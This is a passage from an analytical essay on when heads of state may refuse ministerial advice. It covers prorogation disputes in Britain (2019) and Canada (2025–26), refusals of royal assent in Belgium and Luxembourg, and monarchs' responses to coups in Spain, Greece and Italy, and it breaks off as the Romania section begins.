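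Twomey would allow a prorogation when a government has lost its majority only temporarily. John Tonkin's Labor government in Western Australia lost its majority in 1971 when the Speaker died, and Tonkin asked the governor to prorogue parliament until the by-election. The governor believed that he could refuse, but he agreed because the seat was safe for Labor, the last election was recent and nobody was delaying the by-election. Harper, by contrast, had never had a majority in that parliament, and no by-election was about to give him one.

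### The British Supreme Court's ruling in 2019

On 28 August 2019 Elizabeth II approved an order to prorogue parliament from the second week of September until 14 October, as Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, had advised. Britain was due to leave the European Union on 31 October, and many members of parliament feared that Johnson would take it out without an agreement.

Gina Miller, a campaigner, challenged Johnson's prorogation of parliament in England, and a group of 75 members of parliament and a senior barrister had already gone to court in Scotland. On 11 September the English High Court held that judges could not decide the question. The same day, Scotland's highest civil court held that Johnson had meant to obstruct scrutiny of his government, and that the prorogation was void. Both cases went to the Supreme Court.

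All eleven justices of the UK Supreme Court ruled against Johnson on 24 September 2019 in *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister*. They held that courts can always decide the limits of a power, even when they cannot review how a minister uses it within those limits. They derived the limits of the power to prorogue from two principles: parliament makes the law, which it could not do if ministers could suspend it for as long as they liked, and ministers answer to parliament. A prorogation is therefore unlawful if, without reasonable justification, it stops parliament from legislating or supervising the government.

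Johnson's prorogation took five of the eight weeks between the end of parliament's summer break and the day Britain was due to leave the EU. During a prorogation neither house can debate or question ministers, committees cannot take evidence, and most unfinished bills are lost. The government said it wanted to begin a new session with a Queen's Speech, which sets out its plans and normally takes four to six days to prepare. The only evidence of its reasons was a memorandum from one of Johnson's advisers, which did not explain why parliament had to stop for five weeks. The justices did not need to decide whether his motive was improper. They held that his advice, the order and the prorogation were all void, so parliament had never been prorogued.

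In 2019, the UK Supreme Court assumed that the Queen had to follow Boris Johnson's advice to suspend parliament, and ruled on whether he had been entitled to give it. It did not decide whether she could have refused. This approach spared her a political decision and allowed the dispute to be settled in public, with evidence and published reasons. But parliament had already lost about two weeks by the time the court ruled, and it would have lost no time if the Queen had refused in August.

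### Trudeau's prorogation in 2025

On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once his Liberal Party had chosen a new leader, and that Canada's governor-general, Mary Simon, had agreed to prorogue parliament until 24 March. His minority government had survived a no-confidence motion by 180 votes to 152 on 9 December 2024, but on 20 December the New Democrats' leader, Jagmeet Singh, promised to bring his own. All three main opposition parties were now committed to defeating the government. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, wrote to Simon asking her to tell Trudeau that he must call an election or recall parliament before the end of the year.

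Two citizens, David MacKinnon and Aris Lavranos, relied on the British ruling to challenge the prorogation two days after Trudeau announced it. In *MacKinnon v Canada (Attorney General)*, Chief Justice Paul Crampton of the Federal Court held on 6 March 2025 that courts can decide whether a prime minister's advice to prorogue exceeds legal limits, but that the challengers had not shown that Trudeau's did.

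The government had argued that Trudeau's advice had no legal effect of its own, because the decision was Simon's and she could have refused. Crampton answered that no governor-general of Canada is known to have refused a prorogation. He wrote that the prime minister's advice is in reality the "critical lynchpin", and that the possibility of a future refusal did not put that advice beyond review. He also rejected the government's argument that the only legal limit on prorogation was the constitution's requirement that parliament sit at least once every twelve months.

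But he declined to adopt the British test. Canada has a written constitution, and its Supreme Court lets judges use unwritten principles only narrowly, mainly to interpret the text or fill gaps in it. Britain's parliament had also faced a fixed deadline and laws that gave it a specific role in leaving the European Union. The challengers pointed to the 25 per cent tariffs that the United States was threatening to impose on Canadian goods, but Canada's parliament had no comparable deadline for responding. The prorogation lasted 77 days, more than twice as long as Johnson's, but the House lost only five scheduled weeks of sittings because it would have been in recess for the rest.

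The challengers failed on motive as well. Trudeau had said that the Liberals needed a new leader, but also that parliament had been paralysed for months and needed a fresh start. Crampton found the circumstances "troubling" but could not separate the partisan reasons from the others. He also found no persuasive evidence of when the House would have voted on confidence. One committee chairman had planned for a vote as early as 30 January, but the government called that plan aspirational. Crampton left open whether a prime minister may lawfully prorogue parliament to avoid a vote that is certain to happen.

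*(Pro)Rogue-ish* (2025), on the legal blog Double Aspect, called the outcome a relief, although it said the prorogation had very likely prevented a vote of no confidence. Others would prefer judges to stay out altogether. In CBA National's *Federal Court dismisses prorogation challenge*, a critic named Macfarlane said that courts are not well equipped to handle the unwritten constitution.

A governor-general should sometimes be able to judge whether the House has confidence in a government before the House passes a motion, although both sides in court agreed otherwise. If she had to wait for a motion, a prime minister could always avoid defeat by proroguing before the vote. Still, Simon had less reason to refuse prorogation than Jean had in 2008. The House had backed the government four weeks earlier and had no vote scheduled, and the opposition parties wanted an election rather than a chance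 to govern. Simon could have asked for parliament to return earlier as a condition, as the government's lawyers said Jean had done.

Mark Carney replaced Trudeau on 14 March and advised a dissolution on 23 March, the day before the House was to meet. Members elected in 2021 therefore never voted on whether they had confidence in him. The opposition still got the election it wanted, but against a new Liberal leader.

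The challengers appealed in April 2025. In *MacKinnon v Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), three Federal Court of Appeal judges agreed that the dispute was over but decided to hear the appeal anyway, because Canadian prorogations last about 40 days on average, which is too short for an appeal to finish. The challengers' lawyers have since filed their written reply and the appeal is awaiting a hearing, according to *Canadians challenged the prorogation of Parliament*, an undated page by the Justice Centre, which funds the challenge. The judges will have to decide whether courts can review a prime minister's advice to prorogue at all. If they decide that courts cannot, only the governor-general will be able to stop an improper prorogation before it begins.

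## Can a monarch refuse to sign a law on grounds of conscience?

Byng and Cullen refused requests from ministers. A head of state can also refuse a bill that parliament has passed, by withholding royal assent. For reasons of conscience, King Baudouin of Belgium would not sign an abortion law in 1990, and Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg would not approve a euthanasia law in 2008. Both laws came into force anyway. Belgium's ministers signed in the king's place, and Luxembourg's parliament took away the grand duke's power to approve laws.

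### Whose decision is assent?

In Australia, according to Twomey, parliament's clerks present a bill to the governor-general for assent, and the attorney-general certifies that there is no legal obstacle. Ministers otherwise give no advice on whether to sign. Lawyers have never settled whether the governor-general then acts as part of the executive, on the advice of ministers, or as part of the legislature, on the advice of the two houses.

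Whether assent is an executive or a legislative act matters when parliament passes a bill that ministers oppose. If it is executive, ministers could defeat the bill by advising the head of state to refuse assent, but if it is legislative, they should not advise on it at all. The courts have done little to settle the question. In 2015 a Canadian judge called assent the final stage of the legislative process, but also wrote that the governor-general gives it on the prime minister's advice and must give it to any bill that both houses have passed. Twomey points out that a governor-general could not obey both rules if the prime minister advised a refusal.

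In 1877 the prime minister of New Zealand, Sir George Grey, advised the governor, Lord Normanby, to refuse assent to a land bill. Grey had inherited the bill from the previous government, and parliament had amended it against his wishes. Normanby answered that ministers could oppose a bill in parliament, but he did not see why they should defeat it afterwards if they had failed there. Grey then withheld the legal advice Normanby needed before he could assent. Normanby responded by declining to assent to a bill that gave the government money, and Grey gave way. The colonial secretary in London supported Normanby.

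The British scholar Nick Barber reaches the same conclusion from principle. He argues that the convention on assent exists to keep lawmaking in elected hands, so giving the prime minister a veto would be as undemocratic as giving the monarch one. His argument is persuasive, though ministers have one good reason to advise a refusal, to keep a mistake from becoming law. In 1898 Ontario's lieutenant-governor refused a bill that contained an error, on ministers' advice and with the understanding that the assembly also wanted the bill refused.

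One theory treats assent as an executive act, so ministers answer for it and the monarch need not feel implicated. The other treats it as a legislative act, which makes the monarch one of the lawmakers, as Baudouin saw himself. Neither theory gives the monarch a personal choice about signing.

### Belgium's two days without a reigning king

Belgium's Senate passed the abortion bill on 6 November 1989 and the Chamber of Representatives passed it on 29 March 1990. Abortion remained a crime in general, but Couitenier (1991) explains in *Belgian Politics in 1990* that the bill allowed it in the first twelve weeks for a woman in distress, and later only if her life was in danger or the child would have an incurable illness. The Socialists, Liberals and Greens voted for the bill, and the two Christian Democratic parties voted against it. The prime minister, Wilfried Martens, was a Christian Democrat,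 but he accepted the defeat and kept his coalition with the Socialists together.

The next day Baudouin, a devout Catholic, wrote to Martens. Behrendt and Vrancken (2018), in *L'article 93 de la Constitution belge et l'impossibilité de régner du Roi*, print the letter in full. The king feared that many people would take the bill as general permission to abort in the first twelve weeks, and he asked how disabled people and their families would understand the clause on incurable illness. He thought he would share responsibility for the law if he signed it as the "third branch" of the legislature, alongside the two houses. He asked whether freedom of conscience applied to everyone except the king. But he wrote that it would be unacceptable for his decision to block Belgium's democratic institutions, and he invited the government and parliament to find a legal solution.

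Rumours of a refusal had reached the press, but politicians had not believed them. Senior ministers tried and failed to change the king's mind, according to Septentrion's *Belges, il n'y a plus de Sire!* (1990), a commentary in a French-language review of Flemish and Dutch culture.

Martens replied on 3 April that a bill passed by both houses had to become law. He proposed using Article 82 of the constitution (now Article 93), which covers a king who is unable to reign. Under it, the ministers establish that the king cannot reign and immediately summon the two houses, which appoint a regent. The ministers together exercise the king's powers until a regent takes the oath. Martens argued that Baudouin was unable to reign because he found it impossible to sign the bill and so to act as a branch of the legislature.

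Baudouin agreed the same day. The ministers issued a decree declaring him unable to reign, then signed the abortion law themselves. Melchior Wathelet, the justice minister, signed twice, once as a member of the collective head of state and once as keeper of the seals. Belgians learned from the radio on the morning of 4 April that the government had taken over the king's powers during the night. That day Baudouin told Martens that the reason for his inability no longer applied.

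On 5 April the two houses met together to restore him. Nobody voted against, but more than a quarter of the members abstained. Behrendt and Vrancken give 254 votes in favour and 94 abstentions, while the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian King Back on Throne but Future Remains in Doubt* reported 93 abstentions among 338 members present, which would leave 245 in favour. Baudouin remained king throughout but had no powers for two days. People often call this a brief abdication, but an abdication would have passed the throne to his heir.

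### Unable or unwilling?

Critics called the arrangement a fiction. Behrendt and Vrancken write that the constitution's drafters probably had George III in mind, because Britain had declared him incapable in 1811 after he lost his reason. For nearly a century Belgian lawyers applied the clause mainly to a king with a serious physical or mental illness. Baudouin was well, and his inability lasted only as long as the ministers needed to sign one law. The Liberals, who had voted for the abortion law but were in opposition, found it easy to attack the procedure as unconstitutional.

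The government's defenders could answer that the constitution does not define inability and leaves ministers fairly free to decide how to establish it. Belgium had also stretched the clause before. In 1940 the government in exile declared Baudouin's father, Leopold III, unable to reign because he was a prisoner of the Germans. After the war, in July 1945, a government that did not want him back had parliament pass a law under which only a vote of both houses could end a king's inability. Leopold stayed in Switzerland for five more years. When the houses finally voted for his return in July 1950, strikes broke out, three demonstrators died, and he handed his powers to Baudouin. Baudouin therefore came to power through a dispute over the same clause, and parliament used the 1945 law to restore him in 1990.

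In this precedent, politicians had already used the clause against a king who was healthy and free, but its use in 1990 was no less of a fiction, since Leopold's captivity had at least been a real obstacle when ministers first invoked it. A better defence is that Martens had no other quick remedy, because the abortion law would otherwise have had to wait for a constitutional amendment. According to Brems (2020), in *Gender and the Monarchy in Belgium*, parliament can amend the Belgian constitution only after it has listed the articles open to change and voters have elected a new parliament, which must then approve the amendment by a two-thirds majority.

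The fiction that a king who refuses to sign is unable to reign also carried a risk, which few people needed to consider in 1990 because the king consented. The ministers' decree can suspend a king against his will, and it takes effect before parliament meets. Ministers could therefore suspend a king whenever he refused to sign something, even an act that broke the constitution. The main protection against this is their duty to summon both houses at once.

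Baudouin's argument from conscience is weaker because he could have abdicated, just as most people can resign if their conscience prevents them from doing part of their job. Instead he kept the office and left others to perform the act he objected to. But he never claimed that his conscience should override parliament, and Behrendt and Vrancken read his letter as an implicit admission that he had no veto. He wanted an exemption for himself, and the law came into force a week after the Chamber passed it.

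The Belgian king's claim to share responsibility for the law is harder to accept, because Belgium's countersignature rule makes a minister responsible. Brems writes that the ministers in fact exercise the king's power of assent.

### What Belgium did afterwards

Martens had promised a "structural solution" to prevent a repetition. Most party leaders favoured limiting the king's part in making laws, Couitenier reports, but Herman Van Rompuy, who led Martens's party, opposed any change that would reduce the king to a ceremonial role. Gérard Deprez, who led the French-speaking Christian Democrats, said the king had made an error. In 1991 the prime minister told the Belgian Chamber of Representatives that the government intended to list the article on royal assent for revision, but this did not lead to a revision.

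The text therefore still says that the king approves laws, but lawyers now understand that approval differently. Behrendt and Vrancken describe the king as the state's supreme notary, whose approval certifies that parliament passed a bill properly, not that he agrees with it. They therefore think a repetition is fairly unlikely. El Berhoumi, in *Le régime parlementaire belge, du dualisme au monisme*, agrees that the king may no longer oppose parliament's majority, although the wording of the article leaves him the choice. He cites another Belgian scholar, Jan Velaers, who calls the royal veto "extinguished", which is accurate only if a power can lapse without anyone repealing it.

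The notary theory answers Baudouin's objection better than either of the two older theories of assent, because a notary who certifies a contract doesn't endorse its terms. But it works only if the king accepts it, and the text of the constitution would still support a king who believed, as Baudouin did, that his signature meant agreement.

### Luxembourg removes the power

Under Luxembourg's constitution, the grand duke both sanctioned (approved) and promulgated (formally proclaimed) laws. In 2008 the Chamber of Deputies passed a bill to legalise euthanasia by 30 votes to 26, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. Grand Duke Henri, Baudouin's nephew, said he would not approve it. The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, said he understood Henri's problems of conscience, but that "if the parliament votes in a law, it must be brought into force".

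In December 2008 the Chamber voted by 56 to none, with one abstention, to amend Article 34 so that the grand duke would only promulgate laws (JURIST, *Luxembourg parliament limits monarch's legislative role*, 2008). Henri said he would approve the amendment, giving up the power he had just used. The Chamber held its second vote on the euthanasia bill on 18 December.

Luxembourg's *Loi du 16 mars 2009 sur l’euthanasie et l’assistance au suicide* still opens in Henri's name and orders what follows in his name. Unlike Baudouin, he did not avoid association with the law he opposed. Under the constitutional amendment, however, the monarch now announces parliament's decisions without endorsing them.

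Luxembourg's constitution now makes explicit roughly what Belgian lawyers had come to read into their own. Luxembourg's solution is the better one for a conflict of conscience because it was open and settled the question for later monarchs, without anyone having to pretend that a healthy monarch was unable to reign. The vote of 56 to none suggests that many deputies who had opposed euthanasia thought Henri should not be able to stop it. In Belgium, where the king had already stepped aside and the crisis had passed, a slower procedure and a divided governing coalition probably made the same reform easy to drop.

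A monarch's conscience can still decide whether a bill becomes law where the constitution gives the monarch real power over legislation. Royal Central reports that Prince Albert II of Monaco has since blocked a bill legalising abortion by refusing to sign it, despite its overwhelming support in parliament. Monaco's constitution expressly allows this. Prakke, a Dutch constitutional scholar, grouped the Belgian affair with Britain's struggle over the House of Lords and Franklin Roosevelt's conflict with the Supreme Court as three crises in which democracy won. The Monaco case suggests that the outcome in Belgium depended on the king's willingness to let parliament win.

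### The Medevac and Brexit bills

The question arose again in Britain and Australia in 2019, when the issue was whether ministers who had failed to defeat a bill could have the Queen or governor-general refuse to sign it, as Grey had tried to do. Nobody expected Elizabeth II or the governor-general to refuse on grounds of conscience.

In 2019, Britain's House of Commons passed two bills that the government opposed, both meant to delay the country's departure from the European Union. Both required the government to seek an extension, and the second also required it to agree to one. In Australia, a minority government lost a vote on the Medevac bill, which made it easier to bring sick refugees and asylum seekers from offshore detention to Australia for treatment.

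Some British lawyers thought ministers could properly advise the Queen to refuse assent. John Finnis, an Oxford legal philosopher, defended this view, and Mark Elliott, a professor of public law at Cambridge, disputed it. Supporters of refusal could rely on the ordinary rule that the monarch acts on ministers' advice. They could also object to the procedure, because a bill that affects the Crown's own powers needs the Queen's consent before it passes. This consent is separate from assent, and she gives it on ministers' advice. Critics of the Brexit bills said the bills needed this consent and did not have it.

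Australia's constitution restricts the Senate's power over bills that spend public funds, and opponents of the Medevac bill argued that the Senate's amendments broke this restriction. Australian courts will not strike down a law for this kind of breach, just as British courts will not examine how parliament passed a bill. If nobody else can enforce such rules, refusing assent might be the last way to do so. Twomey finds no authoritative answer to whether a governor-general should refuse assent in that case, and thinks it would depend partly on how much harm the bill could do.

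Twomey prefers parliament to settle these disputes itself. In 2011 Australia's House of Representatives declined to vote on a Senate bill to widen a student allowance, because members doubted that the Senate could start a bill that would increase spending. They put the constitutional rule first even though the government had no majority and some independent members had students in their districts who would have gained. In Britain the Commons passed the Brexit bills knowing about the objection over consent, which the Speaker had dealt with. Twomey gives weight to that deliberate vote, because a refusal of assent would have overruled the House on its own procedure.

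Ministers who advised a refusal would also have faced a legal difficulty after the British Supreme Court's ruling on prorogation in September 2019. If assent is an executive act, judges might review the advice, as they had reviewed Boris Johnson's advice to prorogue parliament. If it is a legislative act, the Bill of Rights, which protects proceedings in parliament from the courts, might prevent such a review. But in that case, Twomey points out, ministers would have no right to advise a refusal.

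Both Brexit bills and the Medevac bill received assent. Governments seldom advise a head of state to refuse assent. Twomey suggests this is because the head of state might reject the advice, which would bring demands for the government to resign, and because the attempt alone could provoke a vote of no confidence. Some writers still think the monarch could personally refuse assent in one case, to a bill that would destroy the democratic basis of the constitution. Such a refusal would protect voters' power to choose their lawmakers, whereas Baudouin and Henri objected to what lawmakers had decided.

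## How have kings stopped a coup or removed a dictator?

Baudouin and Henri lost their disputes because elected politicians could carry on without them. On 23 February 1981, armed men held Spain's elected politicians hostage in their chamber, leaving them unable to act. King Juan Carlos I ordered the army to defend the constitution, and by the next day the coup had failed. Other kings had less success or later lost what they had gained. Constantine II of Greece swore in a military government in 1967 and failed to overthrow it eight months later. Victor Emmanuel III of Italy let Benito Mussolini take power in 1922 and dismissed him in 1943. Michael of Romania arrested his country's dictator in 1944 but lost his throne to the Communists three years later. All four kings had some formal claim to command the army, so that claim cannot explain why soldiers obeyed some of them and not others.

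### The seizure of the Spanish parliament

Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, chose Juan Carlos as his successor and died in 1975. The new king helped the prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, replace the dictatorship with a democracy, which adopted a constitution in 1978. By early 1981 Suárez's party was splitting and inflation was about 15 per cent. Terrorists, mostly from the Basque separatist group ETA, had killed about 100 people in each of the previous two years, many of them soldiers and police. Suárez resigned in late January.

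At 6.22 p.m. on 23 February 1981, the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of Spain's parliament, was voting on whether to make Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo prime minister. Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero burst in with about 200 men of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, who fired shots in the chamber. Nearly all the deputies and every minister were inside. At seven o'clock General Jaime Milans del Bosch, who commanded the Valencia military region, declared a state of emergency without legal authority and sent tanks into the city of Valencia. He hoped the other ten regional army commanders would do the same. The plotters also expected an armoured division to occupy Madrid.

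General Alfonso Armada, the deputy chief of the army staff, instead wanted the captive deputies to elect him prime minister of a coalition of nearly all the parties. He had been the king's instructor and was secretary general of the royal household until 1977, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. For *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F*, the historian Roberto Muñoz Bolaños used the trial record, which Tejero's lawyer gave him. The record shows that Armada met Milans twice in Valencia before the coup and told him that the king supported the plan. Tejero did not know what government Armada had in mind.

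### Juan Carlos's night

Sabino Fernández Campo, Armada's successor as secretary of the household, gave investigators the fullest early account of the palace's actions. *Sumario del 23-F* (Diario 16, 1981) printed his statement. Fernández Campo rang General Juste, who commanded the armoured division near Madrid, and Juste asked whether Armada was at the palace. Fernández Campo said that he was not there and was not expected, and Juste replied that this changed the situation. At about seven Armada offered to come and explain events to the king, who told him to stay at his post.

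Juan Carlos rang the regional commanders. General Antonio Elícegui, who commanded the Zaragoza region, testified that the king rang him at about eight to warn that people were falsely claiming to act in the king's name. The king told him to take orders only from the joint chiefs of staff and to ring the palace if he doubted an order. The king also agreed that the secretaries of state and under-secretaries, the senior officials below the ministers, should meet at the interior ministry. They acted as an interim government, coordinated by Francisco Laína, the director of state security.

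This arrangement kept civilians formally in charge, though the king may not have seen the need for it at first. According to Muñoz Bolaños, the joint chiefs had drafted an announcement that they were taking power themselves, and Juan Carlos favoured it until Fernández Campo explained that it would make the army appear to rule the country.

At about nine Armada proposed going to the Congress to offer himself as prime minister. On the king's instructions, Fernández Campo told him that he could go only on his own account and must not use the king's name. Tejero, a fellow plotter, met Armada there after midnight and saw that his list of ministers included people Tejero regarded as dangerous leftists. Armada's plan failed because Tejero then refused to let him speak to the deputies.

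Juan Carlos appeared on television at 1.12 a.m. Soldiers had occupied the state broadcaster earlier in the evening, and the head of his household had to get their colonel to withdraw them. The king announced that he had ordered the regional commanders to uphold the constitutional order, and that any military measure would need the joint chiefs' approval. Eight minutes later he ordered Milans by telegram to withdraw his troops and tell Tejero to give up. The king wrote that no coup could hide behind him, because "it is against the king", and swore that he would neither abdicate nor leave Spain.

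At four in the morning, King Juan Carlos told Milans that "this must end once and for all", according to Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup*. Milans cancelled his state of emergency before dawn, and Tejero surrendered at about midday. A military court gave Armada a light sentence, but the Supreme Court raised it to 30 years, the same sentence Milans and Tejero received.

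### Could the king give orders alone?

Article 62 of Spain's constitution lists "supreme command of the Armed Forces" among the king's functions (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1978, English text). But under Article 56 his acts are invalid without a countersignature, except for appointments to his own household. On the night of the coup, Tejero was holding everyone who could countersign under Article 64: the prime minister, the ministers and, for a few acts, the speaker of the Congress.

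The constitutional lawyer Ignacio de Otto (1988), in *El mando supremo de las Fuerzas Armadas*, argued that Juan Carlos nevertheless acted lawfully. He distinguished command of a unit, which comes with a particular post, from the authority that any soldier has over those of lower rank. A captain who finds another unit's men misbehaving, for example, may order them to stop even though he doesn't command them. De Otto thought the constitution made the king the highest-ranking soldier. The king normally has no occasion to use that rank, because the government and its generals do the commanding, but he could use it against a mutiny that only he could effectively rebuke. De Otto also argued that the countersignature rule covers formal written acts, not immediate oral orders to restore discipline.

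De Otto's argument has a gap. The king sent his best-known order by telegram and announced another on television, and a minister could have signed either if one had been free. De Otto wanted to avoid relying on necessity, which he accepted as a correct justification but thought dangerous because its limits are so hard to draw. Necessity still seems the better ground. Twomey requires an act of necessity to lead back to constitutional government, and Juan Carlos's orders did that by sending the troops back to barracks and freeing the ministers.

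Belda Pérez-Pedrero (2012), in *23 de febrero de 1981*, objects to giving the king any such power. He points out that Laína had repeatedly ordered the rebels to stop, and that the joint chiefs, who answered to the government, backed the same orders as the king. On this view, the executive was still working without its ministers, and Juan Carlos lent it his influence. He admits that this reading may not do justice to what happened, since many people remember direct orders from the palace. The reading also doesn't meet the terms of Article 64, because an under-secretary is not a minister.

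Some Spanish lawyers have used the coup to argue that the king has dormant emergency powers. Belda Pérez-Pedrero thinks it unwise to derive permanent rules from a few abnormal hours, and this warning is more convincing than his account of the night. When parliament passed a law on states of emergency in June 1981, soon after the coup, it gave the king no special role. The narrowest version of the opposite view, which Belda Pérez-Pedrero reports from Pedro González-Trevijano, would let a king act alone only if the country were in extreme danger, the government could not countersign but would have wanted to, and the king acted publicly. Juan Carlos acted publicly at 1.12 a.m., but his calls earlier in the evening were private.

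### Did he know more than he said?

The plotters all claimed to be acting for the king. Some writers go further and argue that he instigated the operation to remove Suárez. Muñoz Bolaños rejects both that theory and the official picture of three disorganised conspirators. He thinks that conservative politicians, businessmen and officers had planned since 1979 to make Armada the head of a coalition government. They first meant to use a vote of no confidence, but Suárez's resignation made that impossible, so they set out to create an emergency that would force the deputies to accept Armada. In his view, the king had limited knowledge of the plan.

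There is evidence that the king knew of Armada's ambition. Fernández Campo later confirmed that Armada had sent the palace a report proposing a coalition under a neutral figure, who might be a general. The king also met Armada privately in Baqueira, a Pyrenean ski resort, 17 days before the coup, according to Diari Catalunya's *Declassified 23F documents reveal split*. But a coalition that deputies freely voted for would have been legal, so knowing of Armada's ambition is very different from agreeing to an armed assault on parliament.

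The five hours after eight o'clock are harder to explain. Juan Carlos spoke to Milans at about eight, when Milans claimed to be under the king's orders and keeping the peace. Milans's tanks stayed on the streets, and Fernández Campo's statement records no explicit order to withdraw them until 1.20. The telegram also contains the odd remark that after the broadcast the king could "no longer turn back". This could mean that he had been wavering, or equally that he had committed himself in public and Milans should stop hoping. Fernández Campo said that the king decided to go on television once he knew where the regional commanders stood, a delay that could reflect either caution or calculation.

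The king's treatment of Armada and the other commanders is better evidence of his intentions. If he had wanted Armada to succeed, he could have let him come to the palace, and Juste seemed to be waiting to hear that Armada was there. Elícegui's testimony that the king disowned the plotters at eight also deserves some weight. Muñoz Bolaños doubts other parts of it, but Elícegui sympathised with the coup and had little reason to invent an instruction that he then followed badly.

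On 25 February 2026 the government published 153 secret documents about the coup. *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) reports that these are about a quarter of those officials have located. In one, Fernández Campo noted that the king learned of the assault while listening to the vote live on the radio. In another, the plotters list their mistakes, beginning with leaving "the Bourbon" free and treating him as a gentleman. *Declassified documents in Spain lift shadow over former king Juan Carlos* (Spain in English, 2026) reports that this list supports historians' long-held view that the king was not involved. However, *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (Ara, 2026) describes the list as apocryphal, so it is weak evidence. The list would also be consistent with a plot whose leaders had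 assumed that the king would go along with them.

The files also include a damaging report about Juan Carlos. Almost a year after the coup, the intelligence service suspected that he had secretly met some of the main plotters to keep their trial from hurting the Crown. This was only a suspicion, and it concerns his reputation after the coup rather than his part in it. A separate report names at least six of the service's officers who knew of the plan or offered help, and the courts convicted one of them. The released files contain no transcripts of the king's calls to the regional commanders, and the full Supreme Court trial record is still secret. The evidence so far makes it very unlikely that Juan Carlos agreed to the assault, and fairly likely that he knew Armada wanted to govern.

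### Why the Spanish generals held back

During the night General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, who commanded the Madrid region, noted where all eleven commanders stood. He classed three, including himself, as firmly loyal. Milans had already rebelled, and the other seven were doubtful or waiting. By Quintana's account, the commander in Seville was waiting for the others before joining, the one in Barcelona would follow Zaragoza, and the one in the Balearic Islands would follow Milans. The commander in the Canaries became loyal when he heard that Armada meant to be prime minister. He asked why it should be Armada and not another general, and Quintana thought he was referring to himself as the other general.

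Muñoz Bolaños concludes that the coup failed because the army was divided, not because its generals obeyed the king. In Zaragoza, tanks and other units left their barracks at about nine, an hour after the king called Elícegui, and returned within half an hour. Elícegui told Armada that leaving Milans on his own was a dirty trick, but he would not move unless his colleagues did.

Juan Carlos gives himself more credit. Ara reports that he wrote in his memoirs that half of the commanders wanted to join the coup but would not act against him. His account is more compatible with Muñoz Bolaños's than it seems, because a few firm refusals early on can decide the matter when several commanders are each waiting for the others, and Quintana explained his own refusal as loyalty to the king. The king's denials also took away Milans's best argument, because Milans had recruited other plotters by telling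 them that Juan Carlos was behind the plan.

The army's loyalty to Juan Carlos owed little to the constitution. He had inherited Franco's authority over the army before giving up most of his powers, and Belda Pérez-Pedrero notes that even the plotters from Franco's old guard respected the Crown, some because Franco's political testament had asked them to. Many officers also took the words "supreme command" literally, which most Spanish lawyers consider a mistake. Belda Pérez-Pedrero finds it disturbing that a democracy might have survived because its generals misread the constitution and obeyed one man. He adds that nobody has proved that the king's orders, rather than the evident failure of the coup, persuaded Milans to give in.

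### Greece, 1967

Juan Carlos's brother-in-law, the exiled Constantine II of Greece, was among those who rang that night to support him. Constantine had handled a coup very differently. On 21 April 1967, five weeks before a Greek election, a group of colonels under George Papadopoulos seized Athens with tanks and arrested the leading politicians. They announced martial law in the king's name, although he had not signed the decree. Constantine, who was 26, insisted on a civilian prime minister. The colonels accepted a senior prosecutor, Konstantinos Kollias, and the king swore in their government the same day.

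He later said that he had wanted to avoid bloodshed and gain time, but the colonels made better use of the time. They retired officers they distrusted and put their own men in the posts that controlled troops. They could also tell any soldier who had doubts that the king had appointed the government.

On 13 December Constantine flew to Kavala, in northern Greece, where he expected loyal generals to take Thessaloniki and support a new government. Lower-ranking officers arrested the generals. Few Greeks heard the king's recorded appeal to the nation because it went out from a weak transmitter. He fled to Rome before dawn the next day. The colonels abolished the monarchy in 1973, and voters confirmed the decision after the regime fell.

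Greek officers had sworn loyalty to King Constantine, and most of the senior generals were on his side, but he lacked the obedience of the majors and colonels who stood between the generals and their men. In Spain the king could stop a region's troops by persuading one commander, and he began within the hour, before Milans or Armada could replace anyone. Constantine also had few political allies. In 1965 he had refused to let the prime minister, George Papandreou, take over the defence ministry, and Papandreou's resignation led to nearly two years of unstable governments.

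### Italy, 1922 and 1943

Victor Emmanuel III rejected his ministers' advice to declare martial law, which would probably have stopped Mussolini. In late October 1922 Fascist squads occupied public buildings across northern and central Italy and gathered outside Rome. The prime minister, Luigi Facta, had already offered to resign and was governing as a caretaker. Early on 28 October his cabinet decided on martial law and told officials around the country to prepare for it. Facta brought the decree to the palace that morning, but the king would not sign it. The next day the king invited Mussolini to form a government, although the Fascists had only about 35 of the 535 seats in the lower house.

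Historians still argue about why Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign Facta's martial law decree in 1922. He feared a civil war, he may have doubted that the army would fire on Fascists, and he may have worried that his cousin, the Duke of Aosta, would replace him with Fascist help. His defenders can say that Facta's government was weak and on its way out. But the army in Rome was far better armed than the marchers and had prepared to defend the city. Nobody knows whether the soldiers would have obeyed an order to fight, because the king never let anyone give it.

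King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy dismissed Mussolini in 1943, twenty-one years after appointing him prime minister. The Allies had landed in Sicily on 10 July and bombed Rome on 19 July. In the early hours of 25 July the Fascist Grand Council, the regime's highest body, passed a motion by Dino Grandi asking the king to take back command of the armed forces. Nineteen of its 28 members voted for it. The vote did not remove Mussolini, but the constitution of 1848, which he had never repealed, let the king appoint and dismiss ministers. That afternoon the king told him that Marshal Pietro Badoglio would replace him. The Carabinieri, Italy's military police, arrested Mussolini as he left and drove him away in an ambulance.

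The army's leaders had planned Mussolini's arrest beforehand, and it needed only a few dozen men. The Fascist militia hardly resisted. The constitution had given the king a lawful way to act throughout the dictatorship, but he used it only when Italy was losing the war and many Fascist leaders wanted Mussolini out.

The king and Badoglio had prepared much less well for the aftermath. They promised to keep fighting beside Germany while secretly negotiating with the Allies. After General Eisenhower announced the armistice on 8 September, they fled Rome for the south and left most of the army without clear orders. The Germans disarmed hundreds of thousands of Italian soldiers and sent about 600,000 of them to camps. They also freed Mussolini and put him at the head of a puppet state in the north. Italians voted to abolish the monarchy in June 1946, by about 54 per cent to 46.

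### Romania, 1944

In September 1940 King Carol II of Romania gave General Ion Antonescu full powers and abdicated in favour of his 18-year-old son, Michael. Antonescu ruled by decree, without a parliament. Michael kept the title of head of the army and some ceremonial duties. He later said he learned from the BBC that Romania had joined the German invasion of the Soviet Union.

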